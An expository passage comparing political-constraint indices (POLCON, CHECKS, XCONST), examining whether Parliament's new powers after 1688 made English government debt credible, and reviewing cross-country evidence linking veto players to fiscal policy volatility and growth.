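Party fragmentation raises the constraint score of a legislative chamber aligned with the executive, because an executive who depends on several parties has to bargain with them. When the chamber opposes the executive, fragmentation lowers the score because divided opponents find it harder to unite against a bill.

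Henisz calculates scores for three countries in 1990. In the United States, the president was a Republican and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. The states and the courts also count as vetoes, so the minimum score is 0.80. The maximum is 0.87, because Henisz treats two chambers controlled by the same party as one actor. The fragmentation of the two chambers averages 0.49, so the score is 0.80 + (1 − 0.49) × 0.07, or about 0.83.

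New Zealand had a single chamber, controlled by the governing Labour Party, with a fragmentation of 0.49, and a court that Henisz counts as independent. Its score is 0.67 + 0.49 × 0.13 = 0.73. Bolivia had two opposition-controlled chambers but no independent court and no regions with a veto, so its floor is 0. Both chambers had a fragmentation of 0.74, so its score is (1 − 0.74) × 0.80 = 0.21.

Bolivia's score depends heavily on the rule for hostile chambers. If the same chambers had supported the president, the formula would have given 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.59. The difference makes sense if every coalition partner can block a bill while the opposition parties can't cooperate. But a divided opposition does not by itself give a president the majority he needs to pass a bill.

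Fragmentation is also a crude measure of who has to bargain with whom. In *Measures of Political Risk*, Henisz and Zelner concede that they measure it across the whole legislature because they lacked separate figures for government and opposition. *New tools and new tests in comparative political economy*, by Beck, Clarke and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two imaginary parliaments. In one, eleven parties govern against a single opposition party with 49% of the seats. In the other, two parties govern against ten small ones. Both parliaments can have the same fragmentation, although the eleven-party coalition is much harder to hold together. In the paper's data, the correlation between government and opposition fragmentation is only 0.27.

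### With and without courts and regions

The scores above count up to five actors: the executive, two legislative chambers, the courts and regional governments such as states or provinces. Henisz calls this version POLCON V. A second version, POLCON III, leaves out the courts and regional governments. *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz, 2005) gives formulas for both, and they produce quite different scores for the same countries.

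| Country in 1990 | Score with courts and regions | Score from the POLCON III formula |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| New Zealand | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Bolivia | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The United States score in the middle column follows the method in Henisz's original article. The codebook's formula for POLCON V, which uses a ceiling of 0.90 for a country with all five actors, gives the United States a score of 0.85.

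More than half of New Zealand's score of 0.73 comes from its court, yet the country's judges cannot strike down an act of parliament. This means they can protect an investor from officials who break the law, but not from a change in the law itself. Henisz also collected data on who had appointed the judges in 44 countries, and adjusting for this lowered New Zealand's score to 0.40. He and Zelner doubt that a court should count as a completely separate veto, since it may need an independent legislature to stay independent itself. They have the same doubt about regions. POLCON III avoids these problems by leaving out courts and provinces, but it therefore misses those that can stop a policy.

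### Counting veto players

CHECKS is simpler to calculate. Beck and colleagues give a country a score of 1 if its legislative elections are uncompetitive, regardless of its constitution. Otherwise they count the veto players. In a presidential system, they count the president and each legislative chamber. In a parliamentary system, they count the prime minister and each party in the governing coalition.

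The score is reduced where party leaders control their legislators through closed lists, which are ballots that let voters choose a party but not individual candidates. In a presidential system with closed lists, a chamber adds nothing to the score if the president's party is the largest governing party in it. Another version, CHECKS2, adds a point for each veto player whose left, right or centre orientation is closer to the opposition's than to the rest of the government's.

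Under these rules a fifth coalition partner counts as much as a second, even if it holds only three seats. Henisz and Zelner object that this contradicts Tsebelis's theory, in which each additional veto player adds less than the one before. Henisz created the rival index, POLCON, but the objection is fair. POLCON does not fully follow the theory either. In Tsebelis's account an "absorbed" veto player adds nothing, and a researcher must know what the parties want to identify one. CHECKS2 uses a rough measure of party ideology, while POLCON relies on party labels and seat numbers.

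Counting involves judgement too. The economists Nouriel Roubini and Jeffrey Sachs earlier scored 14 rich countries by how divided their governments were. When Beck and colleagues scored the same countries with the same index, the two sets of scores correlated at just 0.53. Beck and colleagues counted Germany's two Christian Democratic parties separately, where Roubini and Sachs counted them as one, and treated Finland as parliamentary rather than presidential. Such choices were enough to remove the link Roubini and Sachs had found between divided government and public debt.

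### Rating what happens in practice

XCONST has a broader scope, measuring how far any "accountability group" limits the executive's decisions, according to the Polity instructions reprinted in Henisz's codebook. The group can be a legislature, a court, the ruling party in a one-party state, a council of nobles, or an army that might stage a coup. The scale has four defined points, with an intermediate category between each adjacent pair.

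| Rating | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited authority | The executive ignores the constitution or repeatedly rules by decree |
| 3 | Slight to moderate limits | The legislature delays decrees; the courts are independent |
| 5 | Substantial limits | The legislature often changes or defeats the executive's proposals |
| 7 | Parity or subordination | The legislature initiates most important laws, or the executive needs its support to stay in office |

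Most parliamentary governments fit the description of a 7 because parliament can dismiss them. New Zealand's government in 1990 also fits it, although the POLCON III formula gives it only 0.33. A prime minister who leads a disciplined majority can be answerable to parliament and still change almost any law. The instructions also list chronic "cabinet instability" in a multi-party democracy as evidence for a 7, though an investor might see such instability as a warning.

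In Henisz's original data, which cover 1960 to 1994, POLCON has a correlation of 0.71 with XCONST, so the two share about half of their variation. Its correlation with the ratings in the *International Country Risk Guide*, a commercial service for investors, is 0.78. When Peru, the Philippines, South Africa and South Korea went through political transitions, POLCON changed in the same year, while the other two measures changed up to five years later or not at all.

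The measures disagree in South and East Asia, among other regions, because several countries there had high ratings but few formal vetoes. Henisz saw the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s as support for his lower scores, but this is one episode, interpreted afterwards. Singapore is also an awkward case for him. He and Zelner criticise measures of democracy that rank Benin and Mongolia above Singapore, which they plainly regard as the better place to invest. But POLCON ranked them the same way in the early 1990s, scoring Singapore at 0.05, Mongolia at 0.07 and Benin at 0.13.

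### Lasting rules or recent behaviour?

In 2004 the economists Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer objected that XCONST and similar ratings measure what rulers did, not what durable rules allowed them to do. A dictator who chooses to tolerate his legislature can receive a better rating than one who bullies it, even though nothing stops him from changing his mind. They also pointed out that the ratings swing from year to year, although lasting constraints should be stable, and that they tend to rise as countries grow richer. If growth improves the ratings, a correlation between the two does not show that constraints cause growth.

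The objection matters a great deal for credible commitment, because an investor who owns a power plant needs to know what the next government will be able to do. The present government's restraint is only indirect evidence of that.

Defenders of the ratings can reply that written rules may be worthless. The Soviet constitution provided for a legislature with two chambers, but no investor should have relied on it. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, whose research was one of the targets, have argued that political power depends on who can organise and apply pressure as well as on the law. As a compromise, the economist Stefan Voigt has proposed measuring the rule and the practice separately. *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database (CCCD)* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2024) provides indicators of how far governments comply with their constitutions.

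The objection also applies to POLCON, which counts institutions but relies on ratings to decide which ones count. In Henisz's 2005 edition, a legislature counts only if XCONST is above 2. A court counts only if XCONST is at least 3 and, where the data exist, the commercial guide's rating for law and order is at least 4. In the original article, he applied each country's average law-and-order rating from 1985–1990 to the whole period since 1960, and he acknowledged that this brought in subjective judgement. These thresholds exclude sham parliaments, but they also mean that a one-point fall in an expert's XCONST rating, from 3 to 2, can lower a country's score from 0.73, the same as New Zealand's, to 0.

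Some countries' scores change sharply. According to the Wharton ESG Initiative's *The ESG Initiative presents an update to the POLCON dataset*, the Philippines' score fell by 0.73 between 2016 and 2021, Mexico's fell by 0.58 and Gambia's rose by 0.76. The initiative links each change to the election of a new president. It explains the fall in the Philippines partly by the killings in Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs, although the formula does not measure killings. The score is meant to change somewhat after an election, because a new majority changes what a president can pass. Guyana's score, for example, rose from 0.24 to 0.37 when a new governing party won a smaller majority under the same constitution. But a score that can change by more than 0.5 after one election is a poor guide for investment in a plant that needs thirty years to recover its cost.

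Counts have the advantage that other researchers can check them. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB 2026), which now maintains the database containing CHECKS, cites the dispute over whether democracy is declining worldwide. Experts tend to report a decline, but the database shows as many countries with competitive elections in 2023 as in 2015. The bank accepts that experts may notice early signs of trouble that a count misses.

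| Measure | Scale | Coverage | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLCON III | 0 towards 1 | 226 countries, 1800–2004, in the 2005 edition | 2025 |
| POLCON V | 0 towards 1 | 200 countries, mostly from 1960 to 2004, in the 2005 edition | 2025 |
| CHECKS | Count from 1 upwards | About 180 countries, 1975–2023 | 2026 |
| XCONST | 1 to 7 | 156 countries, 1800–1994, in the Polity III edition | Polity5, with data to 2018 |

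Researchers who use POLCON may be using different numbers. The Wharton School's *The Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset* lists nine releases since 2000, and the 2025 release changes how the veto points are constructed. According to WeSIS's *Political Constraints III*, a page from a database of welfare-state indicators, the 2022 release added new versions of both indices, with scores that differ from the old ones for a few countries. Many researchers get their data from a compilation by the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, and the series on its *Political Constraints Index III* page stops in 2016.

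### Adding the voters

None of these measures counts a citizen veto. Voters are not among Henisz's five actors. Beck and colleagues consider plebiscites only when scoring how competitive a country's elections are, and they give an unelected ruler a slightly higher score for holding a binding vote on his own rule. Polity's examples of accountability groups do not include the electorate.

POLCON does not account for referendums. Switzerland's score stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 from 1960 to 1994, the same range as Belgium's, although Swiss voters can reject national laws and Belgian voters cannot.

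The Varieties of Democracy project, a large collection of expert ratings, has an index of direct popular votes. The index measures how far citizens can decide matters themselves, so both the citizen veto and the citizen initiative raise it, even though the two can have opposite effects on an investor.

POLCON could be extended to voters by counting the electorate as one independent actor. Suppose a proposer, whether a president or an AI system that drafts policy, faces no check except a referendum on each proposal. The referendum raises the score from 0 to 2/3, because there are now two actors. There is a good argument for counting voters this way. When policy is a point on a line and everyone prefers policies closer to their own position, a proposal wins a majority only if the voter in the middle prefers it to the status quo, so the electorate behaves like a single person with that voter's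 views.

But Henisz's adjustment for a hostile chamber gives a very different answer. With voters in place of legislators, the score is (1 − fragmentation) × 2/3. If voters form two equal blocs, fragmentation is about 0.5 and the score is 0.33. With ten equal blocs the score is 0.07, and if millions of voters each count as a separate party, it is almost 0. The formula for a friendly chamber would give those same voters a score of almost 2/3.

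The result near 0 is the least convincing. Fragmentation weakens an opposition in parliament because its parties have to negotiate a common position, but voters can each vote no for a different reason and the votes still add up. On the other hand, the score of 2/3 depends on the assumption that voters' wishes are unrelated to the proposer's. A proposer who studies opinion polls and drafts whatever the middle voter will accept faces a much weaker check. POLCON also leaves out the power to write the proposal, which a citizen veto does not give voters.

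Even an agreed POLCON score for a citizen veto would not show whether the veto makes policy credible or merely hard to change. POLCON rises when policy becomes harder to change, whether the veto stops the government from breaking a promise or blocks an overdue reform. It also averages over all possible positions of the status quo, while an investor who owns a power plant cares about only one of them. If the government and the voters both want a lower tariff once the plant is built, the voters will approve the cut in a referendum, so the veto will not protect the owner.

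## Historical evidence from England after 1688 and other early borrowers

England's Glorious Revolution is the most famous case of a new veto that seems to have made a government's promises credible. In 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange took the throne from James II, and over the following years Parliament gained much more control over the Crown's money. The new government soon borrowed more than any earlier English king could have raised. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that lenders trusted it because Parliament could now stop the king from breaking his agreements with them. Historians have since tested this explanation against land prices, interest rates, party politics and the experience of other European states.

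### How the Crown treated its lenders

A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay. North and Weingast argue that this reason weakens in wartime, because a king who may lose his throne cares little about his reputation in ten years' time. It also weakens when he finds someone else to borrow from. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

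The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, were short of money even in peacetime. In 1617 the Crown took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. It sold land to cover such gaps, which lowered its income in later years. It also raised "forced loans" by threatening people who refused to lend.

| Year of loan | Amount | Yearly interest | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1604–5 | £111,891 | 10% | About £20,000 still unpaid in December 1609 |
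| 1611–12 | £116,381 | 10% | About £112,000 still unpaid in July 1616 |
| 1617 | £96,466 | 10%, cut to 8% in 1624 | Unpaid until 1628 |
| 1625 | £60,000 | 8% | Unpaid until 1628 |

The loan of 1617 was supposed to last one year. James I paid the first year's interest, kept the principal and made his lenders "agree" to renew the loan every year while paying them nothing. If the Crown repaid the principal in 1628 without back interest, a lender who could have earned 10% elsewhere got back the equivalent of about £44 in 1617 for every £100 he lent.

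The Crown also harmed people who had not lent it money. It sold monopolies over trades that other people were already practising. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number, then sold more and let the price fall to £220. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety. The courts offered little protection, because the king could dismiss judges and a royal court, the Star Chamber, could reverse judgments against him. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but Charles II still suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt in 1672, in what became known as the Stop of the Exchequer.

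### The powers Parliament gained

William wanted to fight France but could not pay for the war himself. Tomkins (2026), in *Money and the Making of the British Constitution*, attributes what followed to "raw politics" rather than constitutional theory, because Parliament would not supply the money unless it had a say over policy.

In North and Weingast's account, Parliament secured its sole right to raise new taxes and gained the right to audit how the Crown spent them. The king lost most of his power to make rules by proclamation and could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. In return, Parliament voted enough taxes to run the government, which removed much of the Crown's motive to cheat.

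The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented wealthy people, who would agree to a change only if it suited them. Without assuming that these people were more honourable than the king, North and Weingast argue that Parliament could not easily abuse its own position, because it could grant money only for purposes that the Crown had proposed, and because independent judges could check both the Crown and Parliament. Anyone seeking a favour at public expense had to win over several veto players.

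The government also designed its loans to make default awkward. It set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, and from 1698 it kept a separate fund in case one of those taxes fell short. In 1694 it invited a group of lenders to form the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government stopped paying interest to the Bank, the Bank would have to stop its own payments, and the government would lose its main source of new loans.

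### The growth of the debt

North and Weingast's evidence is that the government borrowed far more after 1688, at rates that fell over time.

| Year | Government debt | Government spending | Interest on a new long-term loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | £1.8 million | No such loans; 6–30% on short-term loans |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | £7.9 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | £6.0 million | 5% (in 1721) |
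| 1740 | £47.4 million | £6.2 million | 3% (in 1739) |

The debt grew from less than 3% of national income to about 40% in nine years. A borrower who wants nearly seventeen times as much money would normally have to pay a higher interest rate. But the rate fell from 14% on the first long-term loan, in 1693, to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as much less likely to cheat them. Prices rose only modestly, so the government was not inflating the debt away.

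Some of the early fall in interest rates has another explanation. In March 1694 the government borrowed £1 million at 14% and £1.2 million at 8%. The 8% loan founded the Bank of England, so its lenders received a valuable charter as well as interest.

Higher taxes may also explain much of the increase in borrowing. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) reports that tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, and had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Lenders care about a borrower's ability to repay as well as its willingness, and the new government could repay far more. However, this explanation overlaps with credible commitment if Parliament voted the extra taxes only because it could now control how the king spent them.

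### Land prices and interest rates

North and Weingast claimed that after 1688 government debt became credible and private property became safer, but admitted that they had little data on private markets before that date. The economic historian Stephen Quinn, in *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, treats the claim about debt as less contentious than the claim about property.

Gregory Clark (1996) tested the second claim with evidence on land. Suppose a farm earns £5 a year in rent and buyers want a return of 5%, so they pay £100 for it. If they fear a 2% chance each year that the king will take the farm, they need a return of 7%, and the price drops to about £71. If the Stuarts had made property insecure, land should have been cheap relative to its rent before 1688 and more expensive afterwards. According to *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026), Clark instead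 found that the return on land was stable throughout the seventeenth century and that neither the Civil War nor the Glorious Revolution affected it. Rents in the Dutch province of Zeeland, however, did fluctuate in wartime.

This is strong evidence that English landowners already felt secure. It is less informative about lenders, who had no farm to occupy and depended entirely on the king's word. Cox accepts a narrower version of the theory for a similar reason. He thinks the Stuarts were untrustworthy mainly in their dealings with Parliament, rather than in how they treated their subjects' property.

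In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) challenged the claim about government debt itself. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that some of the later fall came from conditions the two countries shared. Britain's borrowing costs were also no lower than those of European states that protected property less well, and its debt per person stayed below Holland's until around 1780. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run. In an earlier working paper, which shares North and Weingast's main title, they reported that the risk premium on British debt rose in the decades after 1688.

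Lenders had a reason to fear war besides its cost. If the exiled Stuarts had returned with French help, they might have refused to pay the debts that William ran up to fight them. Parliament's veto could not protect lenders if a change of regime removed the veto too.

Cox replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust in a government. Charging 30% to a king who may not repay gives him more reason to default, so a careful lender offers him a small, short loan or nothing. Greater trust should therefore first appear as more lending, particularly long-term lending. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693. By Cox's figures it had £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. He also notes that in Sussman and Yafeh's own data the cost of long-term loans fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699, as expected when lenders are getting used to a new borrower.

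Cox's point about lending is persuasive, but it makes the theory harder to test. Loans that were never made have no observable interest rate, so he can only describe the rate before 1693 as "prohibitive". He can compare actual rates for short-term loans, but these fell only a little, from about 10% in the early 1690s to between 7% and 9% later in the decade. Since the 10% rate also dates from after the revolution, this comparison concerns the effect of a bargain between William and Parliament in 1693, not the effect of the change of king.

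### A veto over new debt

North and Weingast argue that Parliament gained a veto over default. Cox also objects that a veto can't prevent a default when the tax behind a loan brings in too little.

Suppose a loan requires £80,000 of interest a year, but the beer duty that Parliament set aside for it yields only £60,000. Lenders will be £20,000 short each year until a new tax passes. The Crown and Parliament must both agree to that tax, so the partial default continues if either refuses. The power plant's owner was in a better position because the status quo was the promised tariff, which stayed in force unless somebody changed it, whereas here the status quo is default.

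According to Cox, Parliament gained a veto over new borrowing. A king who could borrow without Parliament's consent could spend the money first and then tell Parliament to raise taxes or let the lenders go unpaid. With a veto, Parliament could refuse loans that it did not intend to fund. It exercised this power by specifying in its tax bills how much the Crown could borrow against each tax, and never wrote the power into a general law. The loans that Parliament authorised averaged about 5% of the Crown's yearly income under Charles II and James II, and 75% in the first years of William's reign. War explains some of the increase, but the figure was still 46% in 1699–1700, after the war ended.

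William held out against this until 1693, when he badly needed money and his right to collect customs duties was about to expire. Parliament had given James II most of his revenue for life. It granted William the customs for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five years. Cox calculated how much of each monarch's income was at stake in this way:

share at stake = *T* / (1 + *r*)ⁿ ÷ (*P* + *T*)

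Here *T* is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end in *n* years, *P* is the permanent revenue and *r* is the rate at which the king discounts the future. William and Mary, who reigned jointly, had about £2.90 million a year. Cox treats £0.69 million of this as permanent and £2.21 million as ending within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the share is (2.21 / 1.1) / 2.90, or 69%. For James II it was 7%.

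Cutting off the money was still a clumsy threat, since doing so could make England lose a war. Parliament gradually found a better method, which was to hold ministers responsible for the king's acts and force out those it disliked by threatening to withhold funds. Cox regards this as the settlement's greatest achievement, and he doubts that the threat of dethroning the king, which North and Weingast emphasise, influenced day-to-day policy much.

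### Whigs, Tories and the lenders

Parliament's veto would have done little to protect lenders if its members had wanted a default. Landowners dominated Parliament, and they paid heavy taxes to service the debt. The political scientist David Stasavage therefore asked why more power for Parliament should have reassured lenders.

Stasavage argues that the lenders belonged to a winning coalition. The Whigs, one of the two main parties, included many government creditors along with people who cared more about religion or foreign policy. The party took a common position on all these issues, and he stresses that its leaders had ways to make members vote together. The opposing Tories drew more of their support from landowners and the established church.

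Stasavage (2003), in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State*, argues that lenders can form alliances more easily in a society divided over several issues. Suppose lenders hold 20% of the seats in a parliament and landowners hold the rest. If debt is the only issue, the landowners can vote to stop paying interest whenever they like. But if landowners with 35% of the seats care most about toleration for Protestants outside the Church of England, they can vote to pay the interest in return for the lenders' votes for toleration, and the two groups together have a majority of 55%. Stasavage suggests that the balance of partisan forces in France made it unlikely that English-style institutions would have made the king's debts more credible.

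Control of the English Parliament passed back and forth between Whigs and Tories after 1688. In *Partisan politics and public debt*, Stasavage (2007) presents statistical evidence that the credibility of the debt depended more immediately on which party was in power. If the veto alone had protected lenders, these changes of control should have mattered little to them. He argues that the constitutional changes may have spurred the revolution in public finance, but that it became secure only in 1715, when the Whigs began a long period of single-party rule.

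Sussman and Yafeh found a four-decade delay, which fits this account better than a purely constitutional one. But Britain's war with France had ended in 1713, only two years before the Whig Supremacy began, and peace usually makes borrowing cheaper whichever party governs. It is therefore difficult to say how much the Whigs contributed to the later fall in interest rates.

Koyama reaches a similar view by studying the revolution's politics. He examined the alignments of 750 members of Parliament during the Exclusion Crisis of 1679–1681, a struggle over whether to bar the Catholic James from the throne. He argues that James later fell because his pro-Catholic policies drove away his own Tory supporters. He sees the revolution's main achievement as a coalition of powerful people who broadly agreed about the Crown's powers, foreign policy and religion, with secure property rights less central.

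North and Weingast listed the Whigs' commercial supporters among the reasons Parliament left the courts alone. They thought these supporters helped sustain the constitutional settlement, whereas Stasavage treats them as a condition for the settlement to work.

### England beside other borrowers

Other European governments were borrowing more cheaply than England when its long-term debt began. Cox quotes figures from the historian Stephan Epstein for the early 1690s. England was paying 10% on short-term loans, while the Dutch Republic paid 3–3.75% on long-term debt, Venice 4–5%, France 5% and Habsburg Austria 5–6%.

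The Dutch and Venetian rates fit Stasavage's argument, because merchants who lent to these republics also helped to govern them. The French and Austrian rates are harder to reconcile with the view that lenders need a parliament. Cox's explanation is that the continental monarchs had gained enough control over taxes to fund their debts alone. In Castile, the Crown's long-term debt rose from 5 million ducats in 1515 to 83 million in 1600, while its yearly revenue rose almost as fast, from about 0.85 million to 13 million. English kings lacked that control over taxes, and before 1693 they had no agreement with Parliament, which had it.

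Unchecked monarchs could therefore borrow cheaply while their revenue was sufficient, but lenders had less protection when it fell short. Philip II of Spain suspended payments several times in the later sixteenth century. North and Weingast point out that France was close to bankruptcy by 1765, after a war in which Britain had outspent it.

Recent comparisons also complicate the contrast between free England and absolutist Spain. António Henriques and Nuno Palma (2023) compared England, Castile and Portugal over several centuries, using evidence on parliamentary meetings, extraordinary taxes, coinage debasement and interest on public debt. As Koyama reports, they found that checks on Iberian rulers declined gradually, and that Spain's institutions became discernibly different from England's only around the mid-seventeenth century. The gap therefore opened before 1688, and part of it came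 from weakening checks in Spain rather than progress in England. Koyama also cites Henriques and colleagues (2026), who argue that by the eighteenth century England was the only European country with both a capable state and strong constraints on its ruler.

Mark Dincecco's study of European states between 1650 and 1913 separated fiscal centralisation from limited government. He called a state centralised once it had a uniform national tax system, and limited once its parliament had a stable right to control the budget every year. States that had made either change tended to borrow at lower rates than fragmented, absolutist ones. England was centralised by his definition long before 1688, so Parliament's new powers applied to a tax system that could raise money across the whole country. If each province had kept its own taxes, a national parliament with a veto might have had much less revenue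 to promise lenders.

### What one country's history can show

Within a few years of 1688, England had a new king, an expensive war, much higher taxes, a national bank and a stronger Parliament, any of which might have affected lending. North and Weingast argue mainly that the debt rose too suddenly for gradual economic growth to explain it. That is reasonable, but the war and the new taxes came just as suddenly. North and Weingast concede that nobody has the evidence to reconstruct what would have happened if the Stuarts had won.

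Stasavage's comparison of Whig and Tory periods partly addresses this problem, because the constitution stayed broadly the same while the governing party changed. However, it cannot fully separate the effects of the parties from those of the wars they fought or ended. Dincecco's larger sample depends less on one country, but many of his states reformed after wars and revolutions that also changed their finances in other ways. These studies make it likely that Parliament's new powers helped the government to borrow, but they do not isolate the effect of the veto.

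The historical cases better support the view that a veto protects what its holder wants to protect. The English government's creditors were relatively safe when their allies controlled Parliament, and less safe when their opponents did. But a parliament of rich people is not necessarily good for investors in general. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, conclude from a survey of European history that parliaments representing wealth holders have not always favoured growth. If most members own monopolies, for example, they will use their veto to keep competitors out. That policy is credible, but it harms investors who want to open rival businesses.

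## Cross-country statistics on policy volatility

England after 1688 is a single case, and its change of constitution coincided with a major war. Economists have also compared many countries to see whether governments that face more vetoes change policy less erratically. Most of this work is about public spending, because almost every government publishes yearly figures for it.

### Separating policy from circumstances

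Government spending should change when the economy does, so the size of the changes alone is a poor measure of how steady a government's policy is. In *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion*, Fatás and Mihov (2003) therefore estimated how spending normally moves with economic conditions in each of 91 countries between 1960 and 2000. They treated the part of each change that those conditions did not explain as discretionary.

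Arroyo Marioli, Fatás and Vasishtha (2023), in *Fiscal Policy Volatility and Growth in Emerging Markets and Developing Economies*, use a simple version of the method, which they estimate separately for each country:

growth of spending = α + β × growth of output + residual

Suppose α is 2% and β is 0.5. In a year when output grows by 4%, the formula predicts that spending will also grow by 4%. If spending actually grows by 9%, the residual is 5 percentage points. Policy volatility is the standard deviation of these residuals, so a government whose residuals alternate between +5 and −5 has a volatility of 5 points.

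Bad policy scores well on this measure if it is predictable. A government that spends freely in every boom and cuts spending in every slump makes recessions worse, but β captures this pattern, so it doesn't show up in the residual.

The residual also includes some good policy. If an earthquake destroys a city's hospitals, the government should spend more than output growth would predict, and the extra spending counts as volatility. Arroyo Marioli and colleagues found that volatility in developing economies fell after the financial crisis of 2008–09 and jumped in the Covid-19 pandemic, when much of the unusual spending was presumably justified. A low score can mean that a government is steady or that it fails to respond to emergencies. When researchers find that vetoes lower the score, the result is also what critics would expect if vetoes block needed responses.

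### Constraints and the volatility of spending

In Fatás and Mihov's data, POLCON alone accounts for about 54% of the variation in volatility between countries. Its coefficient is −1.869, or −1.377 when the regression includes other political institutions. Since they measure volatility in logarithms, the second coefficient means that a rise of 0.1 in the index reduces volatility by about 13% (e^(−0.1377) ≈ 0.87). Spending that typically strays from its normal path by 8 points would instead stray by about 7. A difference of 0.1 is roughly the gap between New Zealand and the United States in 1990.

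In *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility*, Henisz (2004) examined nine types of fiscal policy, in calm years and in periods of economic upheaval, and found that checks and balances reduce the volatility of both spending and revenue.

Other findings are more mixed. Agnello and Sousa (2014), in *The determinants of the volatility of fiscal policy discretion*, studied 113 countries from 1980 to 2006 and found more volatility in less democratic countries and in those with more government crises, as defenders of constraints would expect. But they also found more volatility in presidential systems, where a simple count of vetoes would lead us to expect less, since the president and legislature are usually elected separately and can block each other.

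Albuquerque (2010) studied 25 countries in the European Union between 1980 and 2007. Countries with better fiscal institutions had steadier spending, but political factors did not seem to matter, apart from the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration. This may be because the countries are too alike. Nearly all were democracies with working parliaments for most of the period, and POLCON separates such countries from each other less sharply than from dictatorships. Henisz warns that his omissions from the index, made for lack of data, reduce the differences between highly constrained countries and so weaken any effect that researchers observe among them. The global correlation may then depend mainly on the contrast between countries with some constraints and countries with almost none.

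### Do constraints stand in for wealth?

Countries with few political constraints also tend to be poor, and poor countries have unsteady budgets for many reasons. Arroyo Marioli and colleagues studied 178 countries between 1990 and 2021. In their simplest regression, spending volatility is 3.9 points in advanced economies that do not rely on commodity exports, 8.9 points in developing economies that do not, and 12.2 points in developing economies that do. Oil revenue could produce a false link between vetoes and steady spending if it makes budgets swing and also helps rulers do without a parliament.

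The regressions in their paper can test this because they add such factors in stages. All three rows in the table also include a rating of how well a country controls corruption.

| Other factors in the regression | Countries | Change in spending volatility when POLCON rises by 0.1 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | −1.13 points | Yes |
| Income per person, type of economy, income from natural resources | 132 | −0.36 points | No |
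| The same, plus fiscal rules, openness to foreign capital, exchange-rate regime and a state investment fund | 77 | +0.40 points | No |

The apparent effect of political constraints is about two-thirds smaller in the second row than in the first, although the sample is almost the same. Arroyo Marioli and colleagues list political constraints among the institutions associated with steadier policy, but that association holds only in the first row. Control of corruption remains significant in all three rows, so it may explain some of what earlier researchers attributed to vetoes.

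The margin of error in the second row runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 0.3, so constraints may still have an effect nearly as large as the one in the first row. Adjusting for income would also remove part of their effect if constraints made countries richer over several generations and richer countries have steadier budgets. This objection to adjusting is weaker for oil, because a country's oil reserves don't depend on its constitution.

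In the same data, fiscal rules are more consistently associated with lower volatility than vetoes are. A fiscal rule is a standing limit on a budget measure such as the deficit or total spending. Each additional rule is associated with 0.7 to 1.2 points less volatility, depending on what else the regression includes. Chile adopted several such rules after the 1990s, created a state investment fund and gave outside experts a role in the forecasts behind its budgets. Its spending became steadier over the next twenty years. Governments may adopt rules because they already intend to be careful, so this evidence does not establish whether the rules caused the stability. But it suggests that a country can steady its budget without giving another body a veto over every change.

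### From steady policy to growth

Fatás and Mihov (2003) estimated that each percentage point of output volatility caused by discretionary fiscal policy lowers a country's growth by more than 0.8 percentage points. In *Policy volatility, institutions, and economic growth* (2013), they measured the effect of policy volatility directly in 93 countries. A one-standard-deviation rise in that volatility lowered long-term growth by about 0.74 percentage points when they followed countries over time, and by more than one point when they compared countries' long-run averages.

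Arroyo Marioli and colleagues estimated an effect of about 0.7 percentage points for a similar change. This is large in a sample where income per person grew by 1.8% a year on average. Over the whole period they studied, it would make a country about 23% richer, enough to close 8% of the income gap between developing and advanced economies.

When Arroyo Marioli and colleagues compared growth with policy volatility alone, however, they found no significant relation, and volatility explained less than 1% of the differences in growth between countries. The relation became significant once they adjusted for initial income, openness to foreign capital and a few other factors. The adjustment is reasonable, because poor countries can grow quickly by catching up with rich ones, and this may hide the damage from their erratic budgets. But the estimate depends on choosing the right adjustments.

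Economists also disagreed about whether policy affects growth at all. In the early 2000s, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, and separately William Easterly, argued that economic policies predict growth only because they reflect the quality of a country's institutions. Fatás and Mihov (2005) confirmed this for the levels of inflation and government spending in *Policy Volatility, Institutions and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of their article. But they found that policy volatility had a strong negative effect of its own, and concluded that political institutions matter to the extent that they shape policy.

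That conclusion relies partly on a technique called instrumental variables. Slow growth can cause erratic policy as well as result from it, so researchers look for an "instrument", something that affects policy but has no other connection with growth. They then study only the part of policy volatility that the instrument predicts. Arroyo Marioli and colleagues use POLCON and control of corruption as instruments. For the method to work, vetoes must influence growth only by making fiscal policy steadier.

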